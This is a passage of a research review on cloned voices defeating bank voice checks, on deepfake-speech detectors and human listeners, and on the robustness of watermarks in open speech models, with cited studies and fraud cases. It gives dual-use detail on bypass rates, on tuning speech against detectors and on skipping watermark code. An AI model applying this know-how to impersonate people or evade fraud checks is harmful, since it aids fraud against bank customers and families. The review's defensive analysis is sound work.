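To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that strangers score 0.10 on average, clones 0.60 and the genuine customer 0.70. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for strangers and 0.10 for the other two.

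| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted | Genuine customers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 0.55 | 0.01% | 69% | 7% |
| 0.70 | under 0.0001% | 16% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 0.47 to 0.55 cuts the number of accepted strangers to a tenth, but more than two-thirds of the clones still pass. The bank would have to turn away half its genuine callers to keep out five clones in six.

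### Three open programs against one verifier

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often voices cloned with open-source programs pass an identity check. The researchers, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, chose 25 men and 25 women at random from AISHELL-3, a public collection of Mandarin speech. They used 20 minutes of each person's speech to train three programs. GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2 generate speech from text, while RVC converts existing speech. Each program then produced 20 minutes of synthetic speech per person.

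The verifier used ECAPA-TDNN, a common design for speaker encoders. Hong and colleagues trained it on VoxCeleb, a collection of more than a million clips, and set its threshold to give a false-accept rate of 0.01%. The table shows how often the clones passed. The last two columns are calculated from the bypass rate.

| Program | Bypass rate | Average similarity to the real speaker | At least one success in two attempts | At least one success in three attempts |
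|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 | 80.8% | 91.6% |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 | 67.6% | 81.6% |

In 100 attempts, an impostor could expect about 56 acceptances with GPT-SoVITS, 83 with Bert-VITS2 and 43 with RVC. If 100 strangers spoke in their own voices, there would be a 1% chance that even one was accepted. The difference comes from the similarity scores. Genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, and so does the average Bert-VITS2 clone.

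The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the bypass rate. For three attempts with GPT-SoVITS, this gives 1 − 0.438³ = 0.916. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. In practice a program probably copies some voices better than others. If it always succeeded with 56.2% of customers and never with the rest, further attempts would not help at all, and the chance would stay at 56.2%. The true figure for three attempts probably lies between 56% and 92%. Either way, locking an account after three failures is a much weaker defence against clones than against strangers.

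Hong and colleagues say in their abstract that clones can easily bypass "commercial" systems, but the only verifier they describe is a research model they trained themselves. They don't report how often it rejected genuine speakers, so it is unclear whether a bank would find the threshold practical. Kamel and colleagues add that the experiment is weak evidence about noisy rooms or the distortion of a real playback channel.

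The amount of speech matters too. Twenty minutes is easy to find for someone with a podcast, but not for most bank customers. Hong and colleagues list much lower minimums, from half a minute to two minutes for GPT-SoVITS and one to five minutes for Bert-VITS2, but they did not measure bypass rates with so little speech, so their results can't be applied directly to a clone made from a short voice message. Newer models such as ZONOS3-Mini clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and score close to the real speaker on similarity, but Zyphra's tests applied no acceptance threshold, so they don't show how often these clones would pass an identity check.

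Kamel and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a commercial voice-morphing tool and a few minutes of speech, and verifiers accepted 80% to 90% of the fakes. Voice checks were therefore vulnerable well before the current open models. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports that a verifier with an equal error rate of 1.0% accepted 51.7% of voices recovered without a reference encoder.

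Kamel and colleagues report that in 2024 Jiang and colleagues generated voices from a single photograph of each person's face, and that many of these voices passed voice checks from WeChat and Microsoft Azure. The attack relies on a statistical link between faces and voices, so it may miss the habits that make a person's speech distinctive. Still, it shows that some commercial checks have accepted synthetic voices made without any recording of the victim.

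### Tests on banks and government services

Most public evidence about deployed systems comes from reporters who tried to get into their own accounts. In 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice uploaded five minutes of speech to ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service. After some adjustments, the clone passed the voice check at Lloyds Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern also used ElevenLabs to get past her bank's voice check, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

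A Guardian Australia reporter used a voice cloned from four minutes of speech to pass a check that protected accounts at the tax office and the welfare agency Centrelink. The reporter disclosed neither the cloning tool nor the number of attempts, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, had said the system included liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is speaking.

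These tests prove that clones can pass, but not how often they do. Reporters can easily get clean recordings of their own voices and know their own account details, and a failed attempt is less likely to become a story. One failure that did get reported was a Business Insider reporter's attempt to fool her own bank with an AI voice generator, which "almost worked", according to AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*.

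After a BBC reporter passed voice checks with a clone, Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. In BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the bank also argues that voice ID is more secure than asking customers for information they know, and that it is only one of several checks. The comparison is fair, since criminals also steal passwords and personal details. But a bank that can't recognise a clone may also miss the fraud that follows. The reporter pointed out that even limited access is useful to criminals. One woman, for example, trusted a caller who claimed to be from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

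Nuance, which supplied the Australian system, referred the Guardian to a blog post. Kamel and colleagues warn that independent figures are hard to find because banks and call centres rarely publish their audits. Their account of working systems therefore relies partly on press reports and suppliers' statements, which they advise against treating as primary evidence of how well attacks work.

Changes to voice authentication would affect many customers. JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank all use it, and the Bank of Ireland's system handles about 11,000 calls a day, according to Kamel and colleagues. They cite surveys in which about 81% of users liked the convenience, while 60% to 70% worried about misuse of their data or security breaches. European regulators have questioned whether a voice alone is strong enough to authorise payments, which is pushing banks to combine it with other checks.

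Replacing voice checks could exclude some people. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people who use government services, one participant said that visual biometrics were inaccessible to them. Voice might therefore be the method they depend on most and the one most exposed to cloning. A bank that drops voice ID needs an alternative that does not depend on sight.

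### Adding a deepfake detector

A stronger system checks both whether the voice matches and whether a person produced it. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides attempts into genuine speech from the customer, genuine speech from somebody else, and synthetic or converted speech. The system should accept only the first. Developers can train a verifier and a detector separately and combine their scores, or train one network to do both.

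*Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) compared such systems on 20,000 pairs of recordings from ASVspoof 5, a difficult public benchmark. Conventional combinations classified 80% to 87% of the pairs correctly. The best system, a language model that the researchers had adapted to compare recordings, reached 89%. One of the conventional combinations was 85% accurate at telling real speech from synthetic.

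Suppose a bank combined the verifier from Hong and colleagues' experiment with a detector that works independently of it and catches 85% of clones. Of 100 Bert-VITS2 clones, the verifier would accept about 83, and the detector would miss about 12 of those. That is a large improvement, but 12% is still more than a thousand times the 0.01% rate for strangers. An impostor with three independent attempts would have about a 33% chance of success. The detector would also reject some genuine customers. The clone estimates are rough and may be optimistic, because the clones that best match a voice could also be the hardest to detect, and because Hong and colleagues found that their own detector did much worse on unfamiliar cloning systems.

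Results vary widely between sets of fakes. Tan and colleagues measured performance with an error score called a-DCF, which combines the rates of rejected customers, accepted strangers and accepted fakes. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that treats every caller alike scores 1. Their design scored 0.13 to 0.14 on a set called SpoofCeleb, about half the score of earlier systems or less. On another set, ASVspoof 5, it scored about 0.60, slightly worse than the earlier systems.

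The choice of defence also matters. In the WildSpoof Challenge (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*), one group of teams built speech generators that had to imitate a target speaker from one or a few recordings, and another group built combined checks. *Natural Yet Challenging to Detect* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry built on F5-TTS, an open cloning model. Three combined checks scored 0.16, 0.26 and 0.52 against it, and no other entry was harder for them. A buyer who knows only that a product includes "deepfake detection" can't tell which of these results to expect.

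Attackers can also target the combination directly. Kamel and colleagues report that their earlier method passed combined systems in 82% of attempts without access to the systems' parameters. The method alters parts of synthetic speech that people can't hear. Telephone lines remove some of those parts, so it may work less well on a call to a bank.

### Frauds on record

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count losses linked to AI. It lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion for all internet crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Cloned voices appear to account for only a small part of this.

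| AI-linked losses reported to the FBI for 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All complaints | $893 million |
| Investment scams | more than $632 million |
| Business email compromise, with AI-written emails and cloned voices | more than $30 million |
| Romance and confidence scams | more than $19 million |
| Distress calls in the cloned voice of a relative | more than $5 million |

The investment figure comes from *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026), and the three smaller ones come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. Together with distress calls, it accounts for about $35 million, or 4% of the AI-linked total, and part of that involved only emails. Cloned voices may also have been used in some investment and romance scams. According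 to an FBI brochure, losses from all business email compromise total $3 billion, about a hundred times the AI-linked losses from it.

These figures depend on what victims noticed. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the FBI counted complaints that "contained references to" AI. Victims who never realised a voice was synthetic would not mention AI, and those fooled by a human impersonator might wrongly blame it. Many victims don't report fraud at all. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, older adults lost $352 million of the AI-linked total.

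Voice fraud against banks rose by roughly 30% in 2025, according to *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026). This is an industry figure rather than an official count, and it may include impersonators who didn't use cloned voices.

In February 2026, criminals took €95 million ($108 million) from Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group. That is about three times the losses the FBI recorded in 2025 for AI-linked business email compromise and distress calls combined. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the group's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign deal. A phone call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. The bank recovered about €53 million, but the criminals converted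 some €36 million into cryptocurrency, and that money is still missing.

The chairman knew the lawyer and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details. The criminals did not need to break into any computer system, and neither source mentions an automatic voice check. Better speaker verification at the bank's call centre would not have stopped them, but calling the lawyer back on a known number might have.

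Reuters also describes a 2025 case in which criminals imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. The money was later recovered. Families face the same trick on a smaller scale. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* said her family agreed on code words to identify genuine calls after older people she knew received fake emergency calls. In July 2026, China's Ministry of State Security urged people to confirm any request involving money in more than one way and warned that mainstream commercial platforms need only three to five seconds of speech to clone a voice, according to CCTV News' *耳听”可能真的“为虚” AI语音技术滥用该如何应对？* (2026).

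### Which programs did the criminals use?

None of these fraud records identifies the program that made the voice, so there is no confirmed link between any of the frauds and an open model. The published FBI figures divide losses by type of scam. Reuters and il Giornale mention only AI technology or tools in the Fideuram case, although Milan prosecutors are investigating a suspect. The Chinese ministry's warning names no tools and gives no number of cases. Kamel and colleagues don't identify the software in their three older cases either.

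That does not show that criminals avoid open models. Investigators are more likely to identify a closed service than an open model, even if criminals use both equally often. A phone call usually leaves no recording to analyse, and speech without a watermark has no label identifying its source. But a commercial service may keep account details, payment records and copies of what its users generate, which investigators can request. The developer of an open model gets no such records when someone runs it at home.

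The reporters' tests are evidence of the risk from closed services, since both Cox and Stern used ElevenLabs. But they ran the tests in 2023, and reporters, unlike criminals, have no reason to hide which service they use. Hong and colleagues show that open programs can now produce voices good enough to pass a research verifier. We don't know how many criminals use these programs, so we can't tell from the fraud figures how many losses a restriction on open models would prevent.

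## Can detectors and listeners recognise synthetic speech?

A good detector recognises nearly all synthetic speech from the programs it was trained on. Its accuracy can fall sharply on speech from newer programs, noisy recordings, or speech tuned to evade it. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on some public tests. People do much worse. In the larger recent experiments, they judged between 50% and 70% of recordings correctly.

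### How a detector works

Most current detectors combine a large network that represents speech with a small one that makes the decision.

The large network learns from unlabelled recordings. The developer hides parts of each recording, and the network learns to predict the missing parts. XLS-R, a widely used example, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. It turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers that describes it in detail.

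The small network, called the classifier, learns from recordings labelled as real or synthetic. A popular design called AASIST compares moments and frequencies in a recording to find patterns typical of synthesis. These patterns often come from the vocoder. They include small breaks in the timing of the sound waves and distortions of the resonances that distinguish vowels. AASIST gives the whole recording one score, and the detector treats the speech as real if the score is above a threshold.

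Hong and colleagues trained this combination on the cloned Mandarin voices they had used to test a voice check. The combination reached an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83%, compared with 1.37% for AASIST alone and 12.43% for an older method based on hand-designed sound measurements. The test used new speakers but the same three cloning programs as the training data.

A large pretrained speech network helps a detector more when the fakes are unfamiliar. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni et al., 2025) compared 15 detectors on 14 data sets. The detector AASIST had an average equal error rate (EER) of 34.5% on its own and 18.0% with a pretrained speech network in front of it and the same training data.

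### The ASVspoof 5 test

ASVspoof is a long-running series of public competitions for deepfake detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for the fifth edition, held in 2024. The genuine speech comes from audiobooks that volunteers recorded at home. It covers about 2,000 speakers, while earlier editions relied mainly on studio recordings of about 100 speakers.

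The organisers and outside experts used 32 algorithms to make the fakes. Eight appear in the training data, eight in the development data, and the other 16 only in the final test, so every entrant faced unfamiliar attacks. Some contributors could test their fakes against detectors and voice checks supplied by the organisers, then improve the fakes. The final test has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, in 12 versions ranging from uncompressed audio to MP3 files, internet calls and Bluetooth.

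Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test are adversarial, a type that ASVspoof had not included before. They pass finished synthetic speech through a filter designed to mislead a detector, a voice check or both. In some earlier editions, a detector could do well by using features unrelated to synthesis, so the organisers made the volume, length and silence at the start and end of recordings more even.

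The competition results appear in a separate paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024).

| Detector | EER in the final test |
|---|---|
| RawNet2, a standard design supplied for comparison | 36.04% |
| AASIST, also supplied for comparison | 29.12% |
| Winning entry trained only on the supplied data | 8.61% |
| Best entry known to be a single detector, outside data allowed | 5.56% |
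| Winning entry with outside data allowed, a combination of detectors | 2.59% |

Both standard designs had done well in earlier editions. Most of the strongest entries used pretrained speech networks, which the rules allowed only in the category with outside data.

Older systems sometimes produced the fakes that were hardest to detect. On uncompressed audio, AASIST had an EER of 1.2% for the open cloning model XTTS, but 23.2% for the older YourTTS. Its worst result was 62.6%, for MaryTTS, a much older kind of program that joins snippets of a person's real speech. An EER above 50% means that the detector usually scored the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. Wang and colleagues could easily hear the joins in MaryTTS's speech, however, so a person might catch some of the fakes that a detector misses. Compression made most attacks harder to detect, and raised the EER for XTTS to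 11.2%.

The filters were also effective. For fakes made with a single program, one filter raised AASIST's EER from 16.4% to 50.0%, the level of guessing.

A low EER does not guarantee that a detector is ready for use. The winning combination would have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had set in advance, because that threshold was meant for scores on a different scale. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but the developer has to do it before the detector is used on real calls.

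### Unfamiliar programs and noisy recordings

Hong and colleagues also tested their detector on eight speech systems whose output was not in its training data. The EER rose from 0.83% to 24.84%. The test had only 326 clips (157 real and 169 synthetic), so sampling error alone could move the result by six or seven percentage points in either direction. Most of the eight systems were closed or available only as demonstrations, for which developers tend to choose their best samples. The experiment therefore shows that unfamiliar speech can defeat a good detector, but it does not measure how well detectors recognise open models.

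Hong and colleagues argue that detectors largely memorise the traces left by the programs in their training data, but their own results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The same detector was trained only on Mandarin, yet it had EERs of just 3.5% and 4.6% on two English data sets from 2021, which were also made with unfamiliar programs. The newer systems were probably harder to detect because their speech was better as well as unfamiliar. Many of the failures that Hong and colleagues examined came from high-quality systems with natural rhythm and breathing.

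Larger comparisons confirm that good results often don't carry over to other data. One open detector tested by Dowerah and colleagues had an EER of 0.12% on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, which it was trained on, but 39.3% on a set of fakes made with neural audio codecs. Across the 14 data sets, the best open detector averaged 13.8% and the best proprietary one 3.1%, though the proprietary detector still reached 9.9% on ASVspoof 5.

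Speech from many current open models is relatively hard to detect. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested a detector on fakes from 138 systems. The detector classified 94.5% of all recordings correctly, but only 83.7% of those from models that predict audio codes one after another, the dominant design among open speech models.

Noise can cover the traces that a detector needs. When Hong and colleagues added background noise with a tenth of the power of the speech, the equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. In Dowerah and colleagues' tests of three open detectors, simulated room echo raised the EER by about half.

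### How much does better training help?

Noise is the easier problem to fix. When Hong and colleagues added noise to the training recordings, the EER fell from 16.24% to 2.55% on noisy speech and from 0.83% to 0.53% on clean speech.

Training on more recent fakes also helps, though not always enough. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma et al., 2026) cites two examples from earlier research. On a data set called SpeechFake, one type of detector had an EER of 23.8% when trained on ASVspoof 2019 and 3.5% when trained on SpeechFake's own training data. When the developers of a similar detector replaced the 2019 data with a newer collection, its EER on deepfakes collected from social media fell from 49.4% to 27.7%, which is still far too high for most uses.

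Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, add a stage between general pretraining and final training in which the large speech network itself learns to tell real speech from fake, using material from many sources. This lowered the EER of every model they tried on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a difficult collection of real-world deepfakes. *Trajectory Dynamics in Self-Supervised Learning Latent Space for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports EERs of 1.51%, 0.98% and 3.21% for a detector built on one of these networks, but on data sets that were also in the network's training material. These figures therefore show how well the detector recognises familiar fakes.

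Developers can also combine the scores of several detectors. In ASVspoof 5, the best combination had an EER of 2.59%, against 5.56% for the best known single detector. The two entries came from different teams, so combining detectors may account for only part of the gap. Running several large networks on every call also takes more computing power.

One advantage of open models for defenders is that anyone building a detector can download them and generate as much training material as they need, whereas a system available only as a demonstration provides a handful of clips. This works only for models the detector's developer knows about, and a private, modified copy may leave different traces.

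Commercial detectors have improved quickly. In September 2025, the three proprietary systems on Dowerah and colleagues' public leaderboard had EERs of 9.9% to 16.3% on ASVspoof 5. Selvarajan and colleagues report that by November 2026 the same leaderboard listed four commercial detectors with EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%. They work for Neural Defend, which sells detection, and measured an EER of 0.14% for the company's own model. That model made 521 mistakes on 680,774 recordings. It caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with adversarial filters, and 99.6% of the fakes from the remaining attack, YourTTS.

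These results are impressive, but ASVspoof 5 has been public for some time, and developers can study its attacks and train on its training data. Audio that has circulated, such as that in Deepfake-Eval-2024, is a better guide to real use. The best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time on that dataset, although those tests predate the newest products. Of the eight test sets that contained both real and fake speech, Neural Defend's model was least accurate on the two in which only part of a recording was fake, followed by one in which the speech had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Selvarajan and colleagues note that their tests don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

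### What the error rates mean for a call centre

Suppose, as before, that a bank's call centre receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them synthetic. The table applies the two error rates that Hong and colleagues measured for familiar and unseen programs.

| | Familiar programs, EER 0.83% | Unseen programs, EER 24.84% |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 99 | 75 |
| Fakes missed | 1 | 25 |
| Genuine calls flagged | 829 | 24,815 |
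| Share of flagged calls that are fake | 1 in 9 | 1 in 332 |

In the first case, staff could reasonably give every flagged caller an extra check, such as calling back on a known number. In the second, they would have to do so for a quarter of all customers, and would still miss 25 fakes.

The example assumes that the bank uses the threshold at which both error rates are equal. Researchers can find that threshold because they know which test recordings are fake, but a bank has to choose its threshold in advance, without knowing which calls are fake. If it chose one that suited familiar fakes, and genuine calls kept getting the same scores, it would still flag only about 829 genuine calls but would miss more than 25 of the unfamiliar fakes, perhaps most of them. The bank might not notice, because the number of alarms would hardly change.

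A better detector would raise far fewer false alarms. Neural Defend's model flagged 0.16% of the genuine recordings in ASVspoof 5 and missed 0.06% of the fakes. At those rates, it would catch nearly all of the bank's 100 fakes and flag about 158 genuine calls. Around two in five flagged calls would be fake, which is workable for a fraud team.

### Speech tuned to fool detectors

A voice-cloning program normally leaves traces by accident, and its developer does not try to hide them. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) tuned a speech generator against two detectors, then tested its output on those two and on a third, AASIST, that was not used in the tuning.

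| Detector | EER before tuning | EER after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, targeted | 5.8% | 43.9% |
| TSSD, targeted | 3.4% | 43.3% |
| AASIST, not targeted | 0.85% | 23.3% |

The two targeted detectors did little better than guessing, and RawNet2 recognised only about 7% of the tuned speech as synthetic. AASIST also became much less reliable. Keeping a detector's parameters private would give only partial protection, because speech tuned against one detector can also mislead another.

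Twenty expert listeners also rated the tuned speech as more realistic than the generator's original output. The filters in ASVspoof 5, by contrast, tended to leave speech that sounded poor. Cui and colleagues suggest that detectors and people may react to some of the same flaws, so removing them helps with both.

The experiment was limited to one speech generator, and Cui and colleagues trained all three detectors on that generator's earlier output. Detectors trained this way start with very low error rates and may rely on traces specific to that generator. None of the three used a large pretrained speech network, and the tests did not include phone lines or other real transmission. It is also unclear how quickly a detector would recover after training on the tuned speech, though the high detection rates for ASVspoof 5's filters suggest that detectors can learn to recognise a known attack.

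This threat is greater for open models than for closed ones, because tuning a generator in this way requires changing its parameters, which customers of a closed service generally can't do.

### Can people hear the difference?

In several recent experiments, people judged whether a recording was real or synthetic. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested 300 people on clones of 220 speakers. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 people judged 40 clones and 40 real voices. The last two studies used clones from ElevenLabs, a commercial service.

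| Experiment | Synthetic speech recognised | Real speech recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50% in each column. In Lavan and colleagues' experiment, people called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Breaths, noises and obvious errors had been removed from all the recordings, which took away clues to both real and cloned speech. Müller and Choong used many older programs, whose speech is easier to recognise. Their listeners recognised about 75% of fakes from older designs, 65.9% from models that predict audio codes, and 61.3% from commercial services. On this evidence, many open models are nearly as hard to recognise as the commercial ones.

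People also mistake a lot of real speech for synthetic. Listeners recognised about 64% of real recordings in the 2026 game, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021, while their accuracy on fakes was almost the same. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real voices. This is plausible, but the 2026 game also used different real recordings, some made at home or taken from the internet, and these may have sounded less natural.

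Listeners' judgement of a recording also depends on the other recordings they hear with it. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. Someone who has just been told about voice fraud may likewise doubt genuine callers.

Practice makes listeners slightly better at recognising synthetic speech. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after each recording, got 67% right in their first five rounds. Those who played more than 15 rounds reached 71%, after which accuracy levelled off. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in English and Mandarin in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand improved results only slightly.

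Two smaller experiments found accuracy below the level of guessing, but neither proves that people are generally that bad. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to the openings of scam calls and classified 37.5% of them correctly. The 16 clips came from only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so a single misleading voice could have had a large effect, and the synthetic voices were generic rather than cloned. The findings about how the listeners reasoned are more useful. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the synthetic speech also contained, and they were often confident when they were wrong.

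Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded synthetic. Five of the six programs used to generate the synthetic speech were open-source. In fully synthetic recordings, listeners marked less than half of the speech. But a listener who correctly suspected a ten-second fake and marked only one second of it would score about 10%. Listeners also rated the quality of real and synthetic speech differently, which suggests that they noticed a difference even when they did not mark it.

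Trained experts also fail to recognise synthetic speech reliably. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners recognised 94% of fully synthetic English sentences made by YourTTS, but only 65% of those made by the newer ElevenLabs system. In Czech, the language of their casework, the figure fell from 84% to 63%. One examiner classified every genuine Czech sentence correctly but missed most of the ElevenLabs fakes, while the other caught all of those fakes but called most of the genuine sentences synthetic. Neither was highly certain about any wrong answer, so an examiner's doubt may still be useful to a court. Two examiners are too few to show how the profession as a whole would perform.

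### Does a clone sound like the right person?

A fraud victim is more likely to consider whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be than whether it is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues tested how well people judge identity by asking another 304 people whether two recordings were of the same person. They were not told that some voices might be synthetic. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, people typically judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical figure was 11% when the recordings came from two real people with similar voices.

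Tang (2026) reported a less alarming result in *VIPBench*, which tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. When listeners compared a clone with genuine speech from the person it imitated, they thought they were hearing two different people 41% of the time. Tang used different speakers and clones, so how well an impersonation works seems to depend a good deal on the voice and the program.

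The best open models have become much more convincing. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which listeners heard a real recording and a clone and had to pick the real one. They chose clones by Qwen3-TTS in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on how the model received the reference voice. Clones indistinguishable from real speech would be chosen in 50% of rounds. Three other open systems, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, fooled listeners in 9%, 6% and 1% of rounds. Google's Gemini model, given the same task, chose the Qwen3-TTS clones in only 11% or 12% of rounds.

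Listeners often noticed that the clones lacked the original recording's background sounds and natural changes in speed and emotion. On a phone call, the victim has no real recording to compare with the voice, and a bad line or pretended panic can hide these flaws.

Knowing a voice well probably helps listeners recognise a synthetic version. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites an experiment in which people told real recordings of their own voice from synthetic versions with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent, rhythm and intonation. But those people were listening for a fake. The chairman of Fideuram had no such warning when a caller used the cloned voice of a lawyer he knew.

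## Does a watermark last when anyone can change the model?

Someone with a model's code and weights can often leave its watermark out, because the code that adds the mark is usually separate from the network that produces the speech. A mark built into the weights is harder to remove, but tests on text models suggest that further training weakens it. Even if nobody tampers with the model, the mark may disappear when the speech passes through a neural audio codec. Several watermarking methods from 2026 withstand codecs much better than older methods do.

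### How a program adds and recognises a mark

Most current watermarking systems train two neural networks together. An embedder makes a small change to the speech, and a detector learns to recognise it. Training distorts the marked speech with noise, filters or compression before the detector receives it, so the embedder learns to make changes that survive. Training also penalises changes that reduce the quality of the speech.

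Some watermarks can only be detected as present or absent, while others carry a message, a string of bits (zeros and ones) that can identify the model or the customer. A detector for these messages reads a string from every recording, even an unmarked one, so its developer has to decide how closely the string must match the expected message.

Suppose the message has 16 bits, and the detector's reading of each bit in unmarked speech is as random as a coin toss. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible strings, so the chance of an exact match is 1 in 65,536. If the developer allows up to two wrong bits, more strings count as a match: one with no errors, 16 with one error, and 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 with two. The false-positive rate is then

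P = (1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536 = 0.21%

In a million unmarked recordings, the strict rule would produce about 15 false alarms and the lenient one about 2,090. The lenient rule is still useful because processing can damage a watermark. The last column below assumes each bit has a 90% chance of surviving.

| Wrong bits allowed | Unmarked recordings flagged | Damaged marks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0015% | 19% |
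| 1 | 0.026% | 51% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 79% |

Real detectors may output some bits more often than others when they process unmarked speech, so researchers usually measure the false-positive rate on recordings. The rate also grows with the number of messages in use. If a service gave each of 10,000 customers a different 16-bit message, about 15% of unmarked recordings would exactly match somebody's message. With 32-bit messages, about one in 430,000 would.

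### What someone with the code and weights can change

A developer can add a watermark after synthesis, during generation or through the model's weights. *P2Mark* (Ren, Yi et al., 2025) points out that anyone can bypass a watermark added after synthesis or to the model's intermediate data by changing a few lines of code.

AudioSeal, WavMark and CRAW watermark the finished waveform, so they work with speech from any model. But anyone who runs the model can save the speech before it is watermarked.

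DuraMark and NeuMark-Native add the watermark earlier, DuraMark by adjusting the length of syllables and NeuMark-Native by changing the codec codes. This works well for a hosted service, whose customers receive only the finished audio. But when the model runs on a user's own computer, the user again controls the program that adds the watermark. NeuMark-Native leaves the original speech model and codec unchanged, so both still work without the marking step.

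A developer can put the watermark in the model's weights by training the network that produces the waveform so that its normal output contains the mark. There is then no separate watermarking step for a user to skip. The user would have to retrain or replace that network to stop it from producing the mark.

Many robustness tests consider only attackers who receive the finished audio. *VocBulwark* (Liu, Li and Yin, 2026), for example, assumes an attacker who knows neither the model's parameters nor the watermarking method. Its results show whether a watermark survives after the audio leaves the model, but not whether the user of an open model will add one.

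### Ordinary processing and neural codecs

Researchers often use two older methods, AudioSeal and WavMark, for comparison. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested both, and a new watermark trained into a neural codec's decoder, on 1,000 recordings. The table shows how often each detector recognised marked speech while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked speech.

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's mark |
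|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| DAC codec, 8 kbps | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| NanoCodec, 1.89 kbps | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
| Mimi codec, 1.1 kbps | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |

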